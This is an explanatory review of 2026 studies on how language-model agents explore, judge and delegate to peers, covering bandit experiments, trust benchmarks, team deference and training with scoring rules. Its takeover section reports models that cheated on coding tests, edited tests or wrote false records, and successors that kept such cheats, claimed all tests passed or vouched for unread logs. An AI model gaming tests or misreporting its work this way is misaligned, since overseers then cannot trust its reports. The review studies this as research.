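A delegator can find out which of two partners is better only by trying both, but each task it gives the weaker one is more likely to fail. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested how language models handle this trade-off. A model had to pass simple arithmetic questions, such as 24 × 3, to one of two simulated peers. Peer A answered 60% of questions correctly and peer B 50%, but the model had to discover this for itself. Each run lasted 50 questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each completed 30 runs.

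Before every choice, the prompt listed how many questions each peer had received, how many it had answered correctly and its success rate. It also included a note that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored. The models therefore didn't have to keep count or come up with the idea of exploring.

Even so, all three models often gave nearly every question to one peer. They settled on it within the first few rounds and stayed with it, sometimes when it was the worse one. GPT-5 explored more than the other two but still often settled early. For comparison, the researchers ran a standard rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), which picks the peer with the highest value of

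observed success rate + √(ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the round and *n* is the number of questions that peer has had. The second term is large for a peer with few attempts, so the rule keeps going back to it. UCB's runs didn't split into two extremes. They formed a single cluster that favored A.

A model could get stuck on the wrong one if it tries each peer once and then always picks the peer with the higher success rate. There is a 20% chance that A fails its first question and B passes. A's rate is then 0%, B's always stays above 0%, and the model never asks A again. There is a 30% chance of the reverse. Half of all runs would therefore be settled after two questions, 40% of them on the wrong peer. This is an extreme form of the selective labels problem.

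### How much of this is bad luck?

Some wrong choices are unavoidable, so a model that ends up preferring B, the weaker peer, hasn't necessarily learned badly. If a model gave each peer 25 questions, A would have the higher success rate only about 72% of the time. The two would tie about 9% of the time, and B would be ahead in about one run in five. But a model that commits after a handful of questions has still failed to gather enough evidence, since so few results are almost no help in telling which peer is better.

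In this test, however, the failure lowers the score only slightly. The table shows the average number of correct answers, out of 50, that each strategy would produce.

| Strategy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always ask B | 25.0 |
| Choose at random | 27.5 |
| Try each peer once, then keep the leader | 27.7 |
| Try each peer 5 times, then keep the leader | 28.0 |
| Try each peer 10 times, then keep the leader | 28.0 |
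| Always ask A | 30.0 |

With a gap this small and a run this short, careful exploration yields about half a correct answer more than choosing a peer at random. But over a thousand questions, trying each peer 50 times before committing to one would yield about 26 more correct answers than trying each once.

The other settings give stronger evidence of a problem. When A was right only 10% of the time and B 50%, Qwen still often gave A nearly all the questions, which meant about 20 fewer correct answers per run. Choi and colleagues suggest that Qwen overreacted to early results, but those would seldom favor A. After five questions to each peer, A would be ahead only about 3% of the time.

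Qwen may have stayed with whichever peer it started with. In a further test, with peers whose success rates were 60% and 40%, it chose the worse peer for most of the last ten questions in 50% of runs, the same rate as if it had picked a peer at random and never switched. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt reduced this to 23%, and giving Qwen the calculated scores reduced it to zero. The prompt's layout may also have contributed, because it had a slot for each peer's success rate. If an untried peer's slot showed 0%, one success by the other peer would have made the untried one look worse.

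In a second experiment, GPT-5 and three small open-weight models discussed graduate-level science questions, and in each round every model chose whose full answer to read. GPT-5 chose Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 cases. Qwen began as the most accurate of the three small models, at 35% against 28% for Llama 3.1 8B and 10% for Mistral 7B, though the researchers present GPT-5's choices as a sign of premature commitment to an arbitrary favorite. After one round of discussion, Mistral rose to 46% and Qwen fell to 24%. A model that kept track of recent results might have switched to Mistral. But Mistral may have improved by copying GPT-5, in which case GPT-5 would have learned nothing new from reading its answers.

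Both experiments measure the models' choices, not their estimates of a partner's ability. In the first, the prompt supplied the success rates, and nobody asked the models how likely a peer was to answer correctly. The models are also old by late 2026 standards. When the researchers repeated the discussions with GPT-5, GPT-4 and two small GPT-5.4 models, whose abilities were closer to one another, an algorithm that forced exploration chose partners about as well as the models did on their own.

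### The same habit without partners

Models also settle early on one option when the options aren't agents. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek choose between two planets 100 times. When both planets paid out gold 25% of the time, the models chose the same planet at least 80 times in 90% to 97% of runs at the least random setting. People in an earlier study split their choices about evenly on average.

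Sticking to one planet was harmless there, because the two were equally good. When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one at least 95% of the time at the same setting. This result may not reflect learning, because the prompt listed the better planet first and the models almost always tried that one first. A habit of staying with the first choice would have scored just as well. Wang and colleagues also allowed only a one-token answer, so the models couldn't reason before choosing.

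Reasoning alone may not fix the habit. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. But how strongly they stated an intention to explore did not correlate with how novel or rare their choices were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground those choices covered. A tool that estimated uncertainty made all three correlations positive. Early commitment to a peer therefore looks like one case of a general weakness at exploring, and is weak evidence about how models judge other agents.

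### Relying on a partner when the rules are known

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) reports a much more favorable result for the newest models. In October 2026, the researchers tested seven models on 324 scenarios, each with three consecutive decisions, in which the model had to delegate work, check it, support a partner or work without one. The prompt stated how partners behaved and all the costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice for each decision.

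The best action is the one with the lowest *expected cost*, which counts later decisions as well as the current one:

cost of an action = expected cost now + Σ P(feedback) × lowest expected cost after that feedback.

In one scenario, the model handles a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a large job of type X. For each job, it can delegate to a partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds but reveals nothing about the partner. Failures on the three jobs cost 4, 8 and 12, while the backup costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. For each type of job, the partner is either good (70% chance), succeeding 90% of the time, or weak (30% chance), succeeding 30% of the time. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change resets the partner's ability at X to good or weak, with equal probability.

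If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%, and the chance of a reset then lowers it to 72.5%. The partner then has a 73.5% chance of completing the last job, so delegating costs 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 on average, less than the backup. If the partner fails the first job, delegating the last one would cost 5.88 on average, so the model should pay for the backup. The result of the Y job should not affect this decision, because ability at Y is independent of ability at X. The expected costs of the two opening choices are as follows.

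| | Delegate the first job | Use the backup for it |
|---|---|---|
| First job | 1.12 | 1.80 |
| Second job | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Third job | 3.27 | 3.50 |
| Total | 6.63 | 7.54 |

Delegating saves 0.68 on the first job and another 0.23 on the third, because the first result helps the model decide whether to delegate again.

The next table gives the share of scenarios in which each model made all three decisions optimally, along with two kinds of choice explained below.

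| Model | All three optimal | Needless tests (of 32) | Chose to learn when it paid (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

Formatting accounts for part of the gap. A reply that the scoring software couldn't read ended the scenario, so Qwen never reached 98 of its 972 decisions and DeepSeek never reached 82. DeepSeek's mistakes were also small, and only Sol had smaller avoidable losses.

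### Too many tests, too much protection

Testing a partner is worth paying for only if some result would change what the delegator does next and the expected saving exceeds the price. In 74 scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two partners before work began, and in 32 of them testing wasn't worth the money. Six of the seven models still bought a total of 108 tests in those 32 scenarios. Of these tests, 61 would have been useless even if they were free, because the best later decisions were the same whatever the test found. The rest had some value but cost too much. In one scenario, six models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later costs by less than 0.05.

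The tests would have made these models' estimates more accurate, so a study that measured only forecast accuracy would have scored them higher, even though they had wasted their money.

Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in what the model had seen of its partner, or in how the observations came about. The difference should have changed the decision in 31 pairs but not in the other five. Gemini, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek correctly changed or kept their decisions in every pair, but the decisions themselves weren't always right. In one pair, a partner on a default contract had either passed or failed a quality check. The cheapest option was to keep the default contract after a pass and to switch after a failure to a performance contract, which costs more but can elicit extra effort. Gemini and Claude Sonnet bought the performance contract after a pass and an even more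 protective guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure, but they were too cautious in both cases.

These models became more careful after a failure, which shows that they had learned about their partner. But measuring only this change leaves out the cost of the extra protection, which the models paid whether the partner did well or badly.

The last column of the table covers 15 scenarios in which the best first action had a slightly higher immediate cost but produced useful information. In one, a model could follow one adviser's travel route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both had a lower expected immediate cost, 1.84 against 1.86, but revealed only whether at least one route had worked. Following one adviser showed whether that adviser was reliable. Over all three decisions, following one adviser cost 8.68 and reserving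 both cost 9.28. Claude Haiku chose the action with the lower immediate cost in all 15 scenarios, and Claude Sonnet did so in 14.

This resembles the early commitment in the arithmetic experiment, since in both cases the model passes up information that would improve its later choices. But seven of the 15 scenarios had a counterpart in which a paid audit provided the same information, and Claude Sonnet bought the audit in all seven. So it didn't avoid gathering evidence in general, but it failed to recognize that dividing the work differently could also provide this information.

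The benchmark is a limited test of learning because the models were given the rules. The prompts listed each partner's possible success rates and their probabilities, so a strong model had no reason to use its own ability as an estimate of its partner's. A real delegator has to work out those numbers itself. Sol's score shows that a current model can use evidence about a partner to make nearly optimal decisions once the problem is specified, but not that Sol would start with sensible assumptions about an unfamiliar partner or explore effectively across 50 rounds. The other models had trouble with more than arithmetic, since giving them the exact updated probabilities corrected some decisions but made others worse.

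### When the team knows who the expert is

Identifying the best partner helps a team only if the team then relies on that partner. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (February 2026), Pappu, El and colleagues had four models discuss each task for four rounds, then took a majority vote on the answer. Some tasks came from research on human teams, such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One model received the experts' reasoning about every item. In one condition, the prompt also identified this model to the whole team.

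Telling the teams who their expert was hardly helped. On the moon task, the teams' rankings had 79% more error than the expert's when the teams didn't know who the expert was, and 82% more when they did. On a similar task about a shipwreck, the figures were 56% and 59%. On a third task, choosing a student president, the extra error fell from 99% to 74% when the expert was named, but the results varied so much that this difference could be chance. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

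The transcripts suggest this happened because non-experts compromised with the expert instead of deferring to it. In one, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because spacesuits control their own temperature, and another member proposed moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three tasks, teams did worse the more their non-experts compromised and better the more they deferred. The voting rule also disadvantaged the expert by giving it only one vote in four. The same averaging made the teams hard to sabotage, and one member told to ruin the ranking did little damage.

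These ranking tasks used only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small models from 2024. The researchers got different results on standard benchmarks, where they used teams that included stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Benchmark | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
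| GPQA Diamond | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

The paper's headline figure, that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert, comes from comparing the first and last columns, so it measures teams that didn't know who the expert was against an ideal that no single model reached. When teams were told who the expert was, they did better than the best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

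That is less impressive than it sounds, because "the expert" changed with every question. Whenever any member had answered a question correctly on its own, the researchers named one that had, so a team that always deferred would have matched the last column. Naming the expert closed about 80% of the gap to that column on SimpleQA, 75% on MATH-500, 55% on GPQA Diamond, 41% on Humanity's Last Exam and none of it on MMLU Pro. These shares are rough because each benchmark had only 100 questions. Still, the stronger teams clearly made some, but not full, use of the information.

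### Trusting models of the same family

When models have no record of their peers' results, they may rely on the peers' labels. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested this in *LLMs Trust Their Own* by showing 12 open-weight models seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. When the peers had no labels, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' wrong one 13.3% of the time.

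| Description of the peers | Same group as the model | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Arbitrary color group | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The evidence that models trust other families less is stronger than the evidence that they trust their own family more, which is the effect the title suggests. The rise from 13.3% to 16.4% with peers from the same family wasn't statistically significant, although it became significant when the researchers left out one unusually conformist model. The fall to 6.9% with peers from another family was significant. That other family was always GPT, so some of the fall may reflect what the models had learned about GPT models in particular.

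The labels seem to have affected conformity directly, without changing any estimate of how good the peers were. Being in "Group Blue" carries no information about ability, yet the models discounted the other color even more than they discounted another family. A preference for one's own family could be reasonable, because a model's own ability is a better guide to the ability of similar models than of different ones, but the color result counts against this explanation.

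We also can't tell whether the labels made the models worse at choosing whom to believe. The majority was always wrong, so ignoring the other group always helped. If the majority had been correct, the same tendency would have led to more errors. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, conformity to unlabeled peers fell to 6.7%, and most of the differences between groups disappeared.

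### Taking over from a weaker model

In the delegation example, the strong model sometimes has to take over a task that the weaker one has started and decide how much of the existing work to trust. That decision also affects what the strong model can learn about its partner. If the weaker model made the tests pass by cheating, a record of passed tests will overstate its capability.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) introduces the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which includes 30 such takeovers. In each, the model under test inherits the messages and files of a weaker model that has cheated on a coding test, endorsed misconduct or written a false record. To pass, it has to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims about it. The researchers count only tasks that the model can complete alone,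 so a failure doesn't just mean that the task was too hard.

Five leading models passed 81% of the takeovers on average, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98%, GPT-6.1 Sol 89%, GPT-6 Astra 84%, Claude Fable 5.1 70% and Claude Opus 5.5 64%. Most of the failures were in coding, where the models failed 56 of 165 takeovers. In 44 of those failures, the cheat was still in the final code.

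Often the model noticed the cheat but kept it. In one task, Kimi K3 had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one input because a faulty test expected that answer. Claude Opus 5.5 described the test as a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and let the faulty test fail. In a similar task, where the earlier model had edited the test itself, Astra left the edit in place and Opus reversed it.

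These results measure whether a model checks and repairs inherited work. Wu and colleagues didn't ask for an estimate of the earlier model's ability.

Showing the new model exactly what the earlier one had changed helped mainly with one kind of cheating. Edited tests survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, but code written to satisfy a faulty test still survived in 16 of 24, down from 22.

Some models also checked less thoroughly when there was more work to check. In a separate coding task, each teammate submitted a test log, and one teammate had deleted entries that revealed a forbidden edit. With one or four teammates, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never vouched for logs they hadn't read. In 74% of runs with sixteen teammates, they read only some of the logs, missed the deletion and still made a claim about all of them. Gemini 4 Argon did this in 6% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra and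 GPT-6.1 Sol read all sixteen logs every time.

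## Does giving a model explicit records of its partners' results help?

Giving a model a running tally of its partners' results doesn't guarantee that it will choose well. In the arithmetic experiment by Choi and colleagues, the prompt listed every peer's attempts and successes, yet the models often settled on one peer within a few rounds. Researchers have also tried stronger kinds of help. Some estimate each partner's ability for the model but leave the decision to it, some use a formula to choose the partner, and others have the model write down its view of each partner before it acts.

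### Giving the model the numbers

In 24 scenarios about matters such as contracts and disclosure, Chu and Huang (October 2026) gave models the exact probability of each possible state of their partner. They could calculate these probabilities because the rules in their prompts determine exactly what a model should believe about its partner. They compared the models' decisions with and without the probabilities, after identical actions and feedback.

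GPT-6 Luna had made six errors in 59 decisions. When given the probabilities, it corrected four of them but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors in 46 decisions and made five new ones. Each model gained one correct decision overall. The remaining errors, five for Luna and seven for Haiku, can't be due to a lack of good estimates, so these models also have trouble turning an estimate into a decision. But each model answered each version only once, so some of the corrections and new errors might have appeared even if the researchers had run the original prompt twice.

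DecisionBench (Gao and colleagues, May 2026) supplied rougher numbers for more realistic work. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, completed function-calling tasks, handled customer-service conversations, and answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools. Each model could hand parts of a task to the other ten. The researchers had used a separate fifth of the tasks to record each model's pass rate on tasks requiring each of seven skills. The table shows how often delegators chose the peer with the highest recorded pass rate for the skill they needed.

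| Information about peers | Scored delegations | Chose the top peer |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| A curator's descriptions, in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% |
| Pass rates, in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% |
| Summaries by two other models, in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% |
| Pass rates, only on request | 122 | 29.5% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that how the information reaches a delegator matters more than what it contains. But the gap between the two pass-rate conditions could be chance (p is about 0.07 if we treat the delegations as independent). The measure also favors those conditions, because it defines the top peer by the same pass rates that the delegators could read. A higher share therefore shows only that the delegators followed the records. The records may not have identified the best partner, since some pass rates came from as few as 11 tasks and the top peer may have been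 lucky.

Delegators who could request pass rates also chose the top peer less often than those who had only names, about 36 times compared with 48. The top peer's share of their delegations was still higher, because they chose other peers far less often, about 86 times compared with 291. The records seem to have discouraged poor delegations more than they encouraged good ones.

Task results barely changed. Average success on GAIA was 40.7% when models saw only their partners' names and 40.8% when they could request pass rates, and none of the four kinds of information significantly changed average quality across the three benchmarks. Results for individual models changed more. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 40.6% to 57.1% on GAIA, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 31.6% to 27.1%, but these are single runs picked from many comparisons.

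Better delegation could still improve results. Gao and colleagues estimate that sending every GAIA question to the peer with the best record would raise average success to at most 67.5%. Much of that possible gain would come from weak models, which could hand over whole tasks. For MiniMax-M2.5, the estimated rise is from 17% to 80%.

### Letting a formula choose the partner

Choi and colleagues' own remedy, Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration (MACE, July 2026), leaves the model to answer questions but not to choose whose answer to read. An algorithm gives each peer the score

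**θ** · **x** + α√(**x**ᵀ**A**⁻¹**x**)

and picks the highest. The first term is the expected reward and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. The vector **x** holds nine numbers. Three measure how much the peer's wording differs from the agent's own answer, and three measure how much it differs from everyone's. The others are the peer's average past reward, the round number and a constant. The weights **θ** are learned separately for each pair of agents. The matrix **A** records the situations in which the agent has already used this peer.

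If **x** contained only the constant 1, the bonus after *n* uses would be α/√(1 + *n*), so it would fall to half its initial value after three uses and a tenth after 99. With all nine numbers in **x**, a peer that has been used often can still get a large bonus in an unfamiliar situation.

The reward depends on the agent's answers before and after it reads the peer's. On questions with a single correct answer, the agent earns 1 for going from wrong to right, 0.5 for staying right, 0 for staying wrong and −0.5 for going from right to wrong. MACE therefore estimates how useful a peer is to a particular agent, and it needs the correct answers while it learns.

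The researchers let MACE learn on half of each set of questions, then froze its weights for the other half. On HotpotQA, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each saw one of ten passages, only two of which were relevant. On the mathematics and science questions, GPT-5 worked with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the average score of all the agents after the last round of the second half. The HotpotQA score measures word overlap with the correct answer.

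| How agents chose a peer | HotpotQA | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 34.2 | 68.3% | 57.6% |
| The model chose, with a prompt to explore | 30.0 | 60.3% | 46.0% |
| At random | 30.5 | 57.6% | 43.9% |
| Always the same neighbor | 31.7 | 54.2% | 45.2% |

The models that chose for themselves had the same nine numbers as MACE. Describing the numbers in words didn't help these models on HotpotQA, so the numerical format probably wasn't the obstacle.

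The HotpotQA gain can't come from learning which peers are capable. All ten agents ran the same model, and the researchers reshuffled the passages for every question, so no peer was better for long. But exploration mattered a lot. Without the uncertainty bonus, MACE's score fell to 24.1, well below random choice. The standard UCB rule scored 29.2, but unlike MACE, it couldn't use the current answers to choose a peer, for example by picking one that disagreed with the agent.

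On mathematics and science, the peers did differ in ability, and the weak agents mainly needed to find GPT-5. Llama finished at 69.5% on mathematics with MACE and 51.9% with random choice. GPT-5 gained nothing on mathematics, finishing at 87.8% with MACE and 88.5% with random choice. Choi and colleagues didn't test MACE without its bonus on these questions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from exploring rather than from better estimates. With a pool of stronger models, MACE's advantage over prompting on the science questions shrank to about four points.

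### Keeping a separate record for each kind of task

MACE handles differences between situations with learned weights. Qiao (2026), in *CADMAS-CTX*, uses a simpler method, published in April, that keeps a separate Beta count of successes and failures for every peer, skill and context. A context combines difficulty (easy, medium or hard), whether the steps depend on one another, and whether the task needs tools, which makes 12 contexts in all. A peer's score is

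mean − 0.5 × standard deviation.

The delegator hands over a task only if the best peer's score beats its own by more than 0.05.

Suppose a peer claims to succeed at 80% of hard coding tasks with dependent steps, and the system gives that claim the weight of two results. The peer's record starts at Beta(1.6, 0.4), with a mean of 0.80, a standard deviation of 0.23 and a score of 0.68. The delegator's own record is Beta(12, 8), which scores 0.55, so the delegator gives the task to the peer. The peer fails, and its record becomes Beta(1.6, 1.4), with a mean of 0.53, a standard deviation of 0.25 and a score of 0.41. The delegator now keeps such tasks for itself, but the peer's record on easy tasks hasn't changed.

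CADMAS-CTX subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, whereas MACE adds a bonus. The penalty protects the delegator from poorly tested peers, but it also makes the selective labels problem worse. A peer with a true success rate of 80% would fail its first task one time in five, and in this example it would then get no more tasks unless the delegator's own record got worse. Qiao argues that losses compared with ideal delegation grow only logarithmically with the number of tasks, but that guarantee applies to rules that add a bonus for uncertainty and doesn't carry over to a rule that subtracts a penalty.

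The rule also leaves out cost. In the software project, the strong model would almost never delegate, because the cheaper model is less likely to succeed at either kind of task.

Qiao tested the method on 300 real software issues with two agents, both running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One specialized in quick local edits and the other in work across a whole repository. This test had only two contexts, isolated issues and issues with chained dependencies.

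| Method | All issues | Isolated | Chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record per skill | 22.3% | 32.1% | 8.4% |
| Separate records, highest mean | 26.5% | 32.8% | 18.2% |
| Separate records, random exploration | 25.1% | 31.9% | 15.6% |
| Separate records, uncertainty penalty (CADMAS-CTX) | 31.4% | 33.5% | 24.8% |

With a single record per partner, the model gave the quick editor chained issues that it couldn't solve, because it had done well on isolated ones. Separate records for the two types of issue gave better estimates and added about four points overall. The penalty, which uses the same kind of estimates more cautiously, added about five, though the figures for the two types of issue imply a gain of about three. Extra exploration didn't help.

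On GAIA, with three GPT-4o agents, CADMAS-CTX scored 44.2%, compared with 38.1% for one record per skill and 35.4% for AutoGen, a framework in which agents coordinate through conversation. Qiao reports 25 questions at the middle level of difficulty, but CADMAS-CTX would have had to answer about 31 of them correctly to get these results. The figures make sense if the counts for the middle and hardest levels were swapped. In that case, the rise from 5% to 18% at the hardest level amounts to only about three questions.

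The results support the formula, but they don't show that records improve a model's own judgement, because no language model in these comparisons read the records and chose for itself.

### Having models write down their judgements

A tally of results doesn't show why a partner failed. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (April 2026), Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues had agents describe their partners on two dimensions from psychology: *competence* (ability, reliability, adaptability and efficiency) and *warmth* (goal alignment, collaboration, trustworthiness and maliciousness). After each interaction, the agent rated its partner on all eight traits from 1 to 7, noted its evidence, and added the profile to its prompt.

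The first tests had Qwen3-8B play 50-round games of the prisoner's dilemma and the *stag hunt* against scripted opponents. In the stag hunt, a player can take a small safe reward or try for a larger one that requires both players to cooperate. Each opponent had a fixed chance of cooperating and a fixed competence, which was its chance of successfully carrying out the move it chose. The baseline agent had the same history and was instructed to reason about it.

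The researchers asked the agents whether each opponent was competent and whether it was cooperative. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true cases the agents identified. A perfect score is 1.

| Measure (F1) | Prisoner's dilemma, baseline | With profiles | Stag hunt, baseline | With profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging competence | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
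| Judging cooperation | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Choosing the best move | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent judged both cooperation and competence better when it had written profiles. In the stag hunt, its play improved greatly but its judgements of competence barely changed, so the improvement must have come from judging cooperation better, making better use of its judgements, or both. The competence question was also easy, because opponents carried out their moves successfully either almost always or almost never, and the agent only had to answer yes or no.

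Abdurahman and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B in longer group tasks, including Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies. They varied which model wrote the profiles. The table shows average task scores over 100 runs.

| Agents | Profiles written by | Werewolf | Bargaining | Coding with a planner | Coding without one | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Nobody | 25.3 | 57.2 | 45.8 | 51.2 | 69.8 |
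| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 29.5 | 57.0 | 50.7 | 53.3 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 58.8 | 50.2 | 52.8 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Nobody | 43.3 | 59.1 | 45.8 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 55.7 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 55.8 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 56.8 | 70.0 |

GPT-4o-mini's profiles tended to be generic and too positive, while Qwen's distinguished more sharply between partners. Abdurahman and colleagues argue that the gains came from the information in the profiles rather than from the extra text. The Werewolf results fit this explanation, but the useful judgement in that game is whether a player is lying. In the research setting, however, Qwen agents did best with GPT-4o-mini's profiles. Swapping two partners' profiles and checking whether the gains disappeared would be a stronger test.

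Coding comes closest to a test of capability. The two models wrote similarly objective profiles on coding tasks, probably because error messages left less room for flattery. Scores rose by four to seven points when a planner divided the work, and by no more than about two points without one. Judging a teammate to be weak may help most when someone can reassign that teammate's work. Both models were small even when the study appeared, so larger models might gain less from writing down what they could already infer.

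### Thin, outdated and mistaken records

Splitting a peer's record by context makes each estimate less certain. If a peer passes 40% of its tasks, 120 results give a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Spread evenly over 12 contexts, they give about 15 points in each. When Qiao moved from 3 contexts to 12 on GAIA, accuracy fell from 44.2% to 39.5%, which erased most of the gain over a single record. CADMAS-CTX can partly compensate by starting an empty context with a few imaginary results based on a neighboring context. This helps if the peer performs similarly in both contexts, but is misleading otherwise.

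The system must also put each task in the right context. On the software issues, a simple text-matching rule did this correctly about 85% of the time. When Qiao added errors until only 70% of the labels were right, the success rate fell from 31.4% to 29.5%. With only 50% of the labels right, the success rate was 21.8%, no better than with one record per skill.

A long record is a disadvantage when the partner changes, because estimates based on Beta counts adjust slowly. The uncertainty penalty hardly helps, since after 90 successes in 100 tasks the standard deviation is only 0.03. In Qiao's simulation of a sudden drop in one agent's ability, CADMAS-CTX sent 4% of tasks to the wrong agent, compared with 19% for a central coordinator. But the coordinator updated its records only once every 20 tasks, so the difference mostly reflects that delay. Qiao suggests gradually discounting old results.

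Written profiles have a similar weakness. Abdurahman and colleagues told agents to look for dominant patterns instead of reacting to single events. This made the profiles steadier when opponents behaved inconsistently, but could make them slow to reflect an abrupt change. The profiles also led agents to talk more, which nearly doubled token use in the tasks with the most conversation.

A mistaken profile is harder to correct than a mistaken count. Anyone with the log can recount a partner's passes and failures, but two readers of the same log may disagree about whether it deserves a 3 or a 5 for reliability.

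## Does training on outcomes teach a language model to predict others?

Training on outcomes can teach a model lessons about its partners that last beyond a single prompt, but what it learns depends on the training signal. Developers could reward a model that delegates a task whenever the task gets done, or they could have it forecast whether its partner will succeed and score the forecast against the result. Both signals use the same outcomes, but only the forecast score depends directly on how accurately the model predicts its partner's success.

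### Rewarding wins and scoring forecasts

Suppose a completed task in the software project is worth 1 point. The strong model passes 90% of tasks, but running it deducts 0.4 points, so doing a task itself earns 0.5 points on average. Running the weaker model deducts almost nothing, and it passes 70% of small fixes and 10% of large changes. The best policy is to delegate the small fixes and keep the large changes, which earns an average of 0.6 points per task if both kinds are equally common. Three quite different delegators could follow this policy.

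| Delegator | Forecast, small fixes | Forecast, large changes | Average reward | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has accurate estimates | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Is overconfident in its partner | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Delegates short tasks out of habit | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

A reward for completed tasks does not favor the accurate delegator, because all three earn the same, but the Brier score does. The difference in their forecasts matters when circumstances change. If the strong model became cheaper and earned 0.8 points by doing a task itself, it should stop delegating small fixes. A delegator that forecasts 0.70 could calculate this, while the other two would keep delegating and lose 0.1 points per fix.

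The Brier score has this effect because it is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B to judge its own answers. When the reward depended only on correctness, the model's stated confidence on a question-answering test was off by 37 percentage points on average, and its AUROC was 0.50. Adding a Brier term to the reward cut the calibration error to 3 points and raised AUROC to 0.69, while accuracy was almost the same (62% with the term and 63% without).

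With some scoring rules, combining the two signals can favor worse partners. Suppose a delegator picks a partner with success probability *p* and forecasts *p*. If its reward is 1 for a success, minus the Brier score, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so it always does better with a better partner. With the logarithmic score, which is also proper, choosing a partner that succeeds half the time gives an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19. The delegator would do better to choose a partner that is certain to fail and predict its failure, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded rule such as the Brier score avoids this problem.

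Larger models also learn from scored forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b on about 7,000 questions on news events, using five proper scoring rules. With the Brier score as the reward, the model's average Brier score on new questions fell from 0.186 to 0.165 and its calibration error fell from 11 points to 6. Its AUROC rose only from 0.72 to 0.75, so it mostly learned to state better-calibrated probabilities and became only slightly better at telling which events would happen. This pattern resembles what Todasco found for feedback in the prompt, although the questions here were about world events rather than other agents' results.

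Systems that delegate usually learn from rewards for finished work. In a pilot for *ToolOrchestra* (2025), researchers told Qwen3-8B to get the best results at the lowest cost, but it sent 73% of its problems to GPT-5. Training can correct such habits. *E³-Orch* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that divides work between a cheap, weak model and a stronger, more expensive one. The weak model's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on competition mathematics and fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks. The trained model may have learned what each model can do, but a rule such as "send household tasks to the strong model" would produce the same shift.

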